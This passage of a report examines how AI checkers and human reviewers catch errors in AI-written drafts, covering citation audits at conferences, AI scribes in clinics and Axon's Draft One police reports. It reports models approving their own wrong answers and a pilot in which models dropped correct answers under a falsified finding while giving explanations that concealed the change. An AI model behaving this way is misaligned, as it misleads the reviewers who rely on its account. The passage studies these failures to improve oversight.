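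Asking the same model several times helps less. In that study, votes beyond the first three to five added little, because repetition removes random errors but not the ones the model makes every time.

Asking the model a narrower question may help more. Jin and colleagues had a model produce a rival answer, identify a visible detail that would show which answer was right, and look for that detail in a new session that contained neither answer. This cut acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer. For the bed-alarm report, the equivalent would be to give the model Lindqvist's article, ask what Lindqvist measured, and only then compare the reply with the draft. Nobody in these studies tried this on reports, but testing it would take little effort.

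The same experiments are a reason to be careful with checkers that rewrite text. Jin and colleagues had models check and correct their own answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but approved by the model. The models corrected at most 6 per cent.

### Better writers make errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. On the mathematics problems, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong model's errors were not simply on harder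 questions.

Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious mistakes. Strong models tended to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it, which left no visible sign of the error. A report can go wrong in the same way. If the draft starts from 40 falls instead of 50, every later percentage may be consistent with the wrong figure.

The checker's detection rate d in the formula for surviving errors therefore falls as the writer improves, which offsets part of the gain from a better draft. An organisation that upgrades its drafting model should retest its checker. The models tested were mostly small open models that are now old, and the checkers had no sources to consult. A checker with access to the hospital's records could find the 50 however smoothly the draft read.

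### Omissions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people and six models to find the same planted errors. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a situation and an AI's explanation of whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Most explanations contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail.

| Planted error | Caught by people | Caught by the six models |
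|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations, so the 39 per cent figure overstates their ability to spot omissions. They caught fewer errors of all kinds when the explanation used confident wording. The models performed inconsistently as well as poorly. When the researchers ran a checker five times on each of 50 explanations with omissions, it caught only 42 per cent of the omissions at least once.

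The wording of the instructions made a large difference. A general request to look for errors caught 31 per cent of omissions. Listing the types of error raised this to 79 per cent, while the false positive rate stayed at 20 per cent. Asking specifically about omissions raised it to 90 per cent, but the checker then objected to half of the sound explanations. If one explanation in ten left something out, about 30 per cent of the flags would be correct with the list and only 17 per cent with the specific question. Listing the types of error therefore seems an easy improvement, while asking only about omissions would give a reviewer too many false alarms.

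These omissions were easier to find than the omission of the two extra nurses, because the checker could see the picture and the description that the missing step concerned. A model without the night rota could not have discovered the extra nurses, whatever instructions it was given.

### Checkers that trust what they are told

Models can show something similar to human automation bias. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) ran a pilot in which four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images. The researchers then gave each model a false finding and let it answer again.

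The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, had answered 13 of the usable cases correctly. It abandoned its correct answer in 10 of them when the false finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned its correct answers more than 80 per cent of the time with either source. The attribution to a radiologist may not explain the difference, because the tool's findings also came in a different format and only if the model asked for them.

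The models' explanations did not help detect the change. They almost never mentioned a conflict and often described visual details that contradicted what the same model had written earlier. A reviewer who read only the final explanation would see a confident account of the image. An instruction to verify the tool's findings seemed to reduce the problem, but the pilot was too small to be sure.

The drafts and sources that a claim checker reads often contain confident statements. If a false sentence attributed to "a senior consultant" can change a model's reading of an X-ray, an authoritative sentence in a report might also change its reading of a table. Tests of a checker would benefit from including a few such sentences among the seeded errors.

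### Products that pair a writer with a checker

Companies already sell or use systems in which a second model checks the first one's work, and the Nordic media group Schibsted is one of the users. In Microsoft's Researcher, an AI agent that writes long reports, a feature called Critique has GPT write the draft and Claude review it. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, the review strengthens the report's structure, completeness and citations. Critique runs by default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft as expecting the two models to be able to swap roles in future.

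Microsoft's own figures come from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on the company's blog by gauravanand (2026), reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88 per cent, above Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the original DRACO paper. Because the two products come from rival companies, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the review. The HBS AI Institute lists mostly Perplexity employees as the benchmark's authors, so Microsoft at least did not create the benchmark itself.

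Accuracy accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. According to Collab365's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher drafts reports then critiques them with rival AIs* (2026), the score for factual accuracy rose by 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 for depth of analysis and 3.0 for presentation. A report that reads better without being much more accurate could make a human reviewer less careful.

Microsoft also offers early users a feature called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. Readers get both reports and a summary comparing them. This doubles the amount of text, but it shows where the models disagree, which a single polished report can hide.

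*Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client*, by Rossignol and Luo, describes a fact-checker that the consultancy McKinsey worked on with MIT students for its own documents. The tool splits a text into claims and has a language model check each against the cited sources, searching the web if those are insufficient or out of date. It highlights doubtful passages and gives the type of error, the evidence and a suggested correction. The team also tried cheaper statistical classifiers, which caught only half of the errors.

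The project's poster reports a precision of 100 per cent, "0 false negatives" and an F1 score of 81.3 per cent on an internal test. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

If precision is 100 per cent, an F1 of 81.3 per cent means that the tool caught about 68 per cent of the errors. That contradicts the claim that it missed none, so the figures must describe different versions or tests. The poster gives no sample sizes. It also gives estimated savings of five minutes per source and two to three hours of each consultant's week. If the true detection rate is nearer 68 per cent than 100, consultants will need some of those hours to look for errors the tool misses.

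## Audits and screening of scientific papers

Several experts usually read a scientific paper before a conference or journal publishes it. The errors they miss show where this kind of human review is weak. Such errors are easiest to find in reference lists, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Auditors have recently found fabricated references in papers from leading conferences, and some conferences now screen for them with software.

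### Fabricated references that passed peer review

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. The researchers' software extracted about 740,000 references and kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or the preprint server arXiv. It then searched four databases for a title at least 90 per cent similar to the cited one, and found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these papers by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fabrication in each.

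Fabricated references were confirmed in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The software wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the unaffected papers from 2024 and 16 per cent of those from 2025, a change too small to explain the rise. Because fabrications were more common in 2025, the share of flagged papers with a confirmed fabrication rose from one in 52 to one in seven.

GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its staff checked every citation the tool flagged. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 confirmed fabrications in 53 papers, though they also give the number of papers as 51. At least 13 of the 100 are in one paper.

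The company has a commercial interest in finding fabrications, and its definition is broad enough to include references to real works with an author dropped or a first name guessed from an initial. But it published the references with its reasons, so anyone can dispute them. One research team replied that it had made a mistake in generating the reference, and named the real article it had meant to cite. The company says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, well above the 72.4 per cent that *CiteAudit* measured.

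In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) quotes the conference's board as saying that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, an author might have given a language model a partial description of a source and asked it only to format the citation. This is a fair point about a paper's findings, but it does not help a reader who wants to look up the source.

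*Testing Our Foundations* covered 5,225 publications on computing education, with 113,588 references. Software and a first round of manual coding narrowed these to 464 suspicious references, and further searches confirmed that 30 were fabricated. These appeared in 14 publications, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Of the 30, 13 were entirely invented and the other 17 gave a real title with at least some false authors.

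| Papers examined | Number | With a confirmed fabricated reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.59% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| Computing education, 2021 to April 2026 | 5,225 | 14 | 0.27% |

The audits used different definitions and searched different parts of the bibliographies, so the table is a poor guide to which field has the worst problem. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 at the language conferences is more reliable, because the same people applied the same method to both years.

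### Why reviewers seldom look up references

The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references. At five minutes each, looking them all up would take a reviewer more than three hours, not counting the time needed to judge the research itself. Reviewers are also short of time. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, and the language conferences may reject a reviewer's own paper if the review is late. Sakai and colleagues argue that this pressure has shifted the aim of reviewing from thoroughness to finishing on time.

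A reviewer who read the reference list without looking anything up would catch few of the more convincing fabrications. Reviewers have to know the cited literature closely to notice that a plausible title doesn't exist, and conferences often assign them papers on unfamiliar topics. About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among dozens of sound ones.

Other fabrications should have been obvious to anyone who read them. Accepted NeurIPS papers cited works by "John Doe and Jane Smith" and by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and gave identifiers that ended in XXXX. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and NeurIPS had told its reviewers that year to flag hallucinations. Most likely the reviewers never read those references. If so, a reminder to be sceptical would have made little difference.

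ACL says reviewers found many non-existent references in papers submitted for its 2026 conference, which led the organisers to reject those papers. ACL doesn't say how many there were, so nobody can work out what share of them reviewers caught.

Peer review can also keep out fabricated references that reviewers miss, by rejecting the papers for other reasons. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues describe a scan of 300 papers under review at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The software flagged 90, and people confirmed a fabrication in 50. Each of these 50 had three to five reviewers, most of whom had missed the fabrication. But only five of the 50 had an average rating of 5 or more out of 10, so the conference would probably have rejected most of the others anyway. Two averaged 8 and would almost certainly have been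 accepted.

### An audit that found 17 per cent instead of 0.14

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. In November İlter withdrew that figure and published another audit of the same papers. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25.

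Most of the original 17.0 per cent came from errors in how the program read PDF files. Text extraction often removed the spaces between words. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program treated the DOI and the text that followed as one identifier, found no record of it in the registry, and counted the citation as a hallucination. This accounts for 116 of the 154 citations that the program classed as broken links, and another 33 had truncated identifiers. Lost spaces also garbled titles, which then matched nothing in the databases.

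İlter traced all 939 of the supposed phantom citations back to the authors' own files.

| What the 939 citations were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the second audit confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Real works with a wrong identifier, sources such as web pages, or references the program could not check | 42 |
| Doubtful references that proved not to be fabricated on manual review | 37 |
| Not references at all, but apparently fragments of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |
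| Fabricated references | 0 |

The program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones. The other four were in a paper that the program processed, but it missed them. The first audit therefore raised 939 flags but found none of the fabricated references.

For the second audit, İlter took the bibliographies from the LaTeX source, the text files from which authors typeset their papers. The new program searched the DOI system, arXiv and two other databases, and it recorded a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found". Of 9,281 references, it confirmed 8,645. Another 41 were real works with faulty identifiers, and 269 were web pages, software and other items excluded from the count. The remaining 326 needed a second search and manual review. Most of these were also valid, including blog posts,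 theses and papers that had changed their titles.

Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric references. One cites a real paper, Self-Refine, with its correct arXiv identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the end of the title. The identifier resolves, and a title search finds a close match, so the added words look like a small mistake. In the second audit, the first automated pass classified eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches, along with 269 other references.

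Comparing authors helped surprisingly little. It flagged 67 references whose titles matched a real work but whose authors did not, and only two of these were chimeric. Five other chimeric references had titles so altered that the search never found the real work, so there was no author list to compare. The last two listed enough of the real authors that the software treated them as variants of the real title.

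Reading the entries revealed clues that the software did not use. The same two invented co-authors appeared on two references. One entry listed its author as "The AI Guy", and another paper credited real systems to pairs of generic names such as George Smith and Lisa Huang. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so one odd entry was a good reason to read the rest of that paper's reference list closely.

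The correction began when a reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how the 17.0 per cent related to the paper's own breakdown of the failures, which attributed 78.5 per cent of them to parsing. That figure might have suggested that the software was misreading its input. Wrona could ask this by comparing two parts of the same paper, without a database. A reviewer with no knowledge of the subject can check a consultancy report in the same way.

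The second audit also used AI. Claude prepared the verdicts on the 326 doubtful references and İlter reviewed them, but no second person checked the results independently. For 280 of them, the verdict relied on the record the software had already found and on general knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. If a language model wrote the chimeric references, another model might find them plausible and miss the errors.

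The second audit probably undercounts fabricated references that combine a real title with invented authors. Its program compared authors only when the title and identifier left doubt, so it would have confirmed such a reference if the title was exact. More than half of the fabrications in *Testing Our Foundations* were of this kind. If İlter's papers had the same proportion, the true rate would be about 0.3 per cent, still far below 17 per cent.

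### Searching for something this rare

If 0.14 per cent of references are fabricated, a reviewer would have to look up about 700 to find one fabrication, which would take about 58 hours at five minutes each. This is a strong argument for screening references with software first, but at that rate even the best cascade in *HALLMARK* would be correct in only one of every 27 flags.

An author who pastes in one invented reference has often pasted in several, whereas a program's reading errors are spread more thinly across papers. Sakai and colleagues found that the number of flags in a paper was a good guide to whether any of them were correct.

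| Papers checked by hand | Number of papers | Affected papers found | Share of checked papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with four or more flags | 77 | 59 | 77% |
| Those with three or more | 168 | 96 | 57% |
| Those with two or more | 694 | 172 | 25% |
| All flagged papers | 2,950 | 295 | 10% |

An organiser with only one free afternoon should start with the 77 papers, but checking only those would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers. Those 236 each had three flags or fewer, and the researchers had to check almost 3,000 papers to find them.

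### How ICLR and ACL combined software with people

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. Its organisers used a system that extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in several databases and on the web. ICLR reported that the system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated into English.

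Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of reviewers, therefore checked the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. If they confirmed a fabrication, the conference rejected the paper outright (a desk rejection), and the authors could appeal. This was a sensible use of human effort, because each person had a specific reference to look up instead of a whole bibliography.

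It also means that human checking mainly corrected the software's false alarms. Apart from the ordinary reviewers, nobody was looking for fabricated references that the software had missed. In the earlier formula for surviving errors, h′ would therefore be close to 1, and the result would depend almost entirely on the software's detection rate. ICLR does not report that rate, how many papers it rejected for fabricated references, or how many appeals succeeded.

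The available totals are hard to reconcile with GPTZero's sample. If a sixth of all submissions contained a fabrication, as in that sample, about 3,250 papers would have been affected, but ICLR made only 779 desk rejections for all reasons combined. Some affected papers may have been among the 5,042 that authors withdrew, and the two teams may have used different definitions. The sample may also have been unrepresentative, since Esau and colleagues themselves expected to find only hundreds more. Finally, the screening may have missed a great many affected papers.

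ICLR also screened its human reviewers' work. It ran two detectors of machine-written text on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had classed as entirely generated. A reviewer who hands the paper to a language model adds another automated check, and may not have read the paper or the review.

ACL screened papers much later in the process, after accepting them. According to the chairs' message in ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the chairs ran a tool called WisPaper on the final versions, which no longer had to be anonymous. Programme chairs and senior area chairs reviewed every flagged citation and confirmed references to non-existent works in over 100 papers, roughly 2 per cent of the 4,459 accepted for the main programme and its companion volume, Findings. Sakai and colleagues found about 1 per cent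 in the same two categories a year earlier, using a different method.

The organisers rejected all of these papers, although some authors had probably booked their travel. According to an undated update now at the top of ACL's statement, it was decided at a meeting with the association's executive that affected papers "must go through the normal resubmission process". The update doesn't describe the arrangement it replaced, but the wording suggests that authors had been offered, or had hoped for, a quicker way to have their papers reinstated. Under the final decision, deleting the false reference was not enough to restore a paper's place. The chairs advise future conferences to run the check at submission as well as before publication, which would spare reviewers from assessing papers that the conference will later reject.

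There is no agreement that papers with fabricated references should be rejected. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) describes the choice conferences faced after the NeurIPS findings between retracting such papers and letting the authors correct them. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties based on a fabricated reference alone, because authors can unknowingly copy one from a search engine or a reference manager. ACL requires authors to confirm every source, whoever or whatever produced the citation.

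Innocent errors can look like fabrication. One reference in İlter's audit credits an article in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", who did not write it. The name resembles that of the article's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so a program that collects bibliographic details probably mistook the illustrator for the author. İlter did not count the reference as a fabrication, but an organiser checking it in a hurry might have.

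Distinguishing hallucinated references from badly formatted ones matters more as the penalties grow. According to GPTZero, EMNLP 2026 will run the company's checker on every reference in every submission, and senior committee members will verify the flags. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* warns that the conference may reject a paper with hallucinated citations and bar all its authors from EMNLP 2026 and 2027. If the human check misses a false positive, EMNLP could bar a student for both years because a co-author formatted a reference badly.

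### Errors that nobody flagged

All these counts are minimums. The language-conference audit did not check references that did not mention arXiv or one of the conferences, and its title search would have accepted a real title with false authors. The computing education audit had similar gaps. Neither ICLR nor ACL has published a check of the papers that its software passed, so a conference that finds 100 affected papers can't tell how many it missed.

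Organisers could narrow this down by picking 300 unflagged papers at random and having people look up every reference. If they found no fabrications, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged papers contained one. At 39 references per paper, this would take around 1,000 hours, which is a lot for volunteers but not for a conference with thousands of reviewers. Planting errors in test papers would take less work, but the result would depend on how closely the planted errors resembled real ones.

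Another approach is to estimate the total number of hallucinated references without identifying individual ones. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a study by Zhao and colleagues of 111 million references. They compared the share that matched no known work before and after language models came into wide use, and attributed the increase to hallucination. They estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. The method accounts for the citation errors people already made before language models, but it cannot show which references are false, and any other change in what people cite would distort the estimate.

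Screening references also does not check the rest of the paper. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten papers on arXiv that contain blanks marked "TBD" or notes saying that their results are not real. A note in one paper describes the numbers in its tables as "simulated placeholder results" to be replaced with actual ones. Shah found the papers with an automated search and then checked them by hand, discarding many ambiguous matches. The notes do not prove that the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone, but it is hard to believe that every author reread the final text. A reference checker would pass these papers if their sources were real. Shah's search could find them only because of the blanks and notes, and an invented result without a note would look like any other number in a table.

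## Newsrooms, clinics and police: drafts checked by the person who knows the facts

Journalists, doctors and police officers who correct drafts about their own work can compare the text with what they remember. Their checks ought to be quicker and more reliable than those of peer reviewers, who have to look up references they did not choose.

People who know the facts seem to check short drafts quickly, and they correct many wrong details. But they are less likely to notice what a draft leaves out, and there is little evidence on how many errors remain in the documents they approve.

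### Headlines and summaries in Norwegian newsrooms

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model proposes headlines, search terms and similar details for about 200 articles a day. A second model checks each proposal before a journalist sees it. VG belongs to Schibsted. Across all the Schibsted newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six proposals in October 2026, according to Trattner (2026) in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. A journalist then checks the remaining proposals, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

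The one-in-six figure counts rejections, some of which may have been mistaken. Trattner does not say how many were justified or how many bad proposals got through, so the figure can't give a detection rate. The order of the checks still makes sense. A false alarm about a citation takes a person several minutes to resolve, but when the checker wrongly rejects a headline, the newsroom loses only a machine's suggestion, so the checker can be strict.

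Bergens Tidende, a regional daily that Schibsted also owns, does not currently let AI write its articles. It uses AI to write a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks this version first, then an editor does.

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it again | 1 to 2 minutes |

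By these estimates, the AI saves a reporter between one and nearly five minutes per story. The paper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories a day, so together they save roughly 15 to 100 minutes a day. If the editor would not have read a version written without AI, the saving is smaller and could disappear.

The estimates are plausible, but nobody timed the work, and the people who made them have an interest in the experiment. Trattner discloses that Schibsted and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper he also consulted.

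Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a correction, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing. He wrote that hallucinations "almost never" occur, though he can count only those that somebody noticed. The paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, called hallucinations "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI-generated content in general, whereas Vold meant summaries of articles that reporters had just finished. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors, or that a reporter who knows the story may spot them faster, but cannot separate the two explanations.

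### AI-drafted notes in clinics

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. Summarising a consultation is harder than summarising a finished article, because people interrupt each other, mumble and change their minds.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, in which 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The doctors evaluated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

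| Error in the draft | Drafts affected, of 356 | Rated 4 or 5 for potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something from the visit wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two thirds of the drafts had no reported problem, but 19 drafts (5.3 per cent) contained an error with one of the two highest ratings. One told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. If the other drafts were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error before review.

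The doctors had volunteered to try the software, and most evaluated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. They were also judging records of their own consultations, and the study could count only the errors and omissions they noticed, so 18 per cent is a minimum.

The software's vendor supplied figures on editing for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 143 notes (14.9 per cent) unchanged. Many drafts needed no correction, so the unchanged notes are not alarming in themselves. It is harder to explain why one doctor changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another 69.3 per cent. The first may have had simple cases or may have barely read the drafts. The researchers did not match the edits to the errors, so they can't say whether anyone corrected the advice about aspirin. They suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time, since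 a rise could mean that doctors have become less vigilant.

When doctors do edit, they mostly change facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 consultations at another Californian health system. It identified 713 edits by 73 clinicians and sorted them by content. An edit could fall into more than one category.

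| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and laboratory orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Style | 7.2% |

In one example, the draft gave a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump", and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Others replaced "due to" with "likely due to", or corrected a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. These edits changed the medical content as well as the wording. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final versions were correct. They also selected notes that somebody had edited, so their study shows what careful reviewers fix but does not measure how often reviewers check drafts carefully.

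### Errors left in signed notes

The most direct evidence on how many errors remain after human review comes from an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on AI scribes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This large improvement supports having a person check drafts, but the error rate after review was still about an eighth of the original.

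This figure may not apply to AI scribes. Speech recognition only converts speech into text, but a scribe also selects what to keep, so it can omit a fact even if it gets every word right. Its drafts also read more smoothly, which may hide mistakes. But a newer system may make fewer errors to begin with.

Some errors are strange enough for anyone to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch drafts that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. The paper's cardiologists also caught a line that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described a history of cancer treatment. This mistake is more dangerous because the sentence would look normal in another patient's record.

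Small changes can be even harder to spot. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, a geriatrician told Glauser that his scribe had recorded that a patient didn't drink alcohol, when the patient had two drinks a week. He corrected the error immediately. O'Kane and colleagues describe a dental test in which an instruction to wear a device for at least 16 hours a day was changed to at least ten minutes. The dentist who gave the instruction should recognise the mistake, but a colleague who read the record a year later might not.

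### An audit in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province chose AI scribes for its doctors. The government's purchasing agency had approved 20 vendors, although evaluators had found inaccuracies in notes generated by most of their products.

The tests used two simulated consultations. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that nine of the 20 products invented information, such as referrals and orders for tests. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), 12 recorded wrong information and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health. Two consultations are too few to estimate an error rate, but the missed mental health details are hard to attribute to chance, because nearly every product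 had this problem.

Doctors objected that the audit ignored their own review of the notes. Henry Li, an emergency doctor, also told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had since improved. Both points are reasonable. The audit measured errors in drafts, which don't become medical records until a doctor approves them. But the doctors who argued that their review matters cited only their own experience and had no figures on how many errors it catches.

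The auditor found that the software did not require users to confirm that they had checked a note, and recommended making confirmation mandatory (CP24, 2026). The responsible minister replied that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescriptions. Mandatory confirmation would remind doctors to read the note and record who had accepted responsibility for it, but it would not prove that they had read it.

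### Why omissions escape someone who was in the room

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found omissions in the notes of all of them. Having been present helps a doctor find these omissions. In the study by Guo and colleagues, nearly a third of the word-level changes were pure insertions. But finding an omission places a different demand on memory than finding a false statement.

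Each sentence in a draft note prompts the doctor to check whether it is true. If the note gives the wrong dose, she only has to recognise the mistake. But if it leaves out that the patient mentioned losing weight, she has to remember this without a prompt and then notice that it is missing. O'Kane and colleagues give the same explanation.

The doctor's memory of the visit may also fade before she checks the draft. In the Davis pilot, doctors evaluated a draft a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, when they could already have seen several other patients. A long, detailed note may seem complete, and O'Kane and colleagues report that notes often became longer after clinics introduced AI scribes.

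Reading the draft may change what the reviewer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report of it. Misinformation in the report impaired their memory of the incident and influenced their view of it. Monitoring the report for errors, or watching body-camera footage, largely reduced these effects.

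The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there would probably remember it better. The experiment also tested false statements, not omissions. Even so, it weakens the assumption that a reviewer can check the draft against a fixed memory.

An AI scribe that relies on audio alone will miss a limp or the label on a medicine bottle unless somebody describes it. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found fewer omissions when a scribe could also use video. In simulated interviews about patients' medicines, the version with video left out 10 of 2,160 pieces of information, but it recorded another 36 incorrectly.

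People also forget things that were said, and a recording keeps them. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant and invented detail. The doctor and the AI scribe therefore tend to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. The doctor still has to add what she saw and concluded, and she is least likely to do so when the draft already seems complete.

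### How Draft One writes a police report

Police reports raise the same problem with higher stakes, because prosecutors use them when deciding whether to charge someone. Axon, which supplies body cameras to many American police forces, sells a program called Draft One that writes a first version of the report from the camera's audio.

When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and speech-recognition software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft five minutes later. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Axon engineers, says the language model does not use these details, so that the draft reflects the transcript and does not draw conclusions about the suspect.

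The program does not analyse the video, so Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do. The current version also analyses the transcript before drafting and suggests details that the officer might add by typing or speaking. This is a sensible way to reduce omissions, because it prompts officers for missing facts before a polished draft can hide the gaps. However, the suggestions come from the transcript, so the software may not prompt officers for something that nobody mentioned.

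The language model then writes about 200 to 800 words. The officer edits the draft and types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it in detail and will testify to its accuracy if necessary. By default, the program does not write reports on felonies or arrests, though a police force can change this.

Draft One has several other features meant to make officers read the text. Where the transcript lacks necessary information, the draft contains a blank marked INSERT, and the officer can't submit the report until the marker is gone. But an officer could delete the marker without adding the information, and the blanks cover only the gaps that the model detected.

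A police force can require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words in a draft. This measures how much officers edit more than whether the report is accurate. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can reach the threshold without checking a fact. An officer whose draft is already perfect still has to alter it. For comparison, the median clinical note in the Davis pilot had 9 per cent of its words changed, although the two companies may count edits differently.

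An officer who uses a separate records system can copy up to half of the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the program requires a signature. Also, when an administrator creates a new type of user account, Axon's default settings let its users read transcripts but not watch the videos. Unless someone changes these settings, an officer could have to check the draft against a transcript that contains the same transcription errors.

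### Seeded errors and airport threat images

Draft One has an optional setting that inserts absurd sentences, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal whose hideout is inside a painting. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has argued against AI-written police reports, describes similar sentences about a flying squirrel. It also quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that police agencies had given "not-great feedback" (ACLU, 2024).

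Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they notice the weapon, and they learn that it was a test whether or not they noticed it.

| | Airport threat images | Draft One's seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to real problems | Close | None |
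| What the reviewer must do | Examine the bag | Skim for nonsense |
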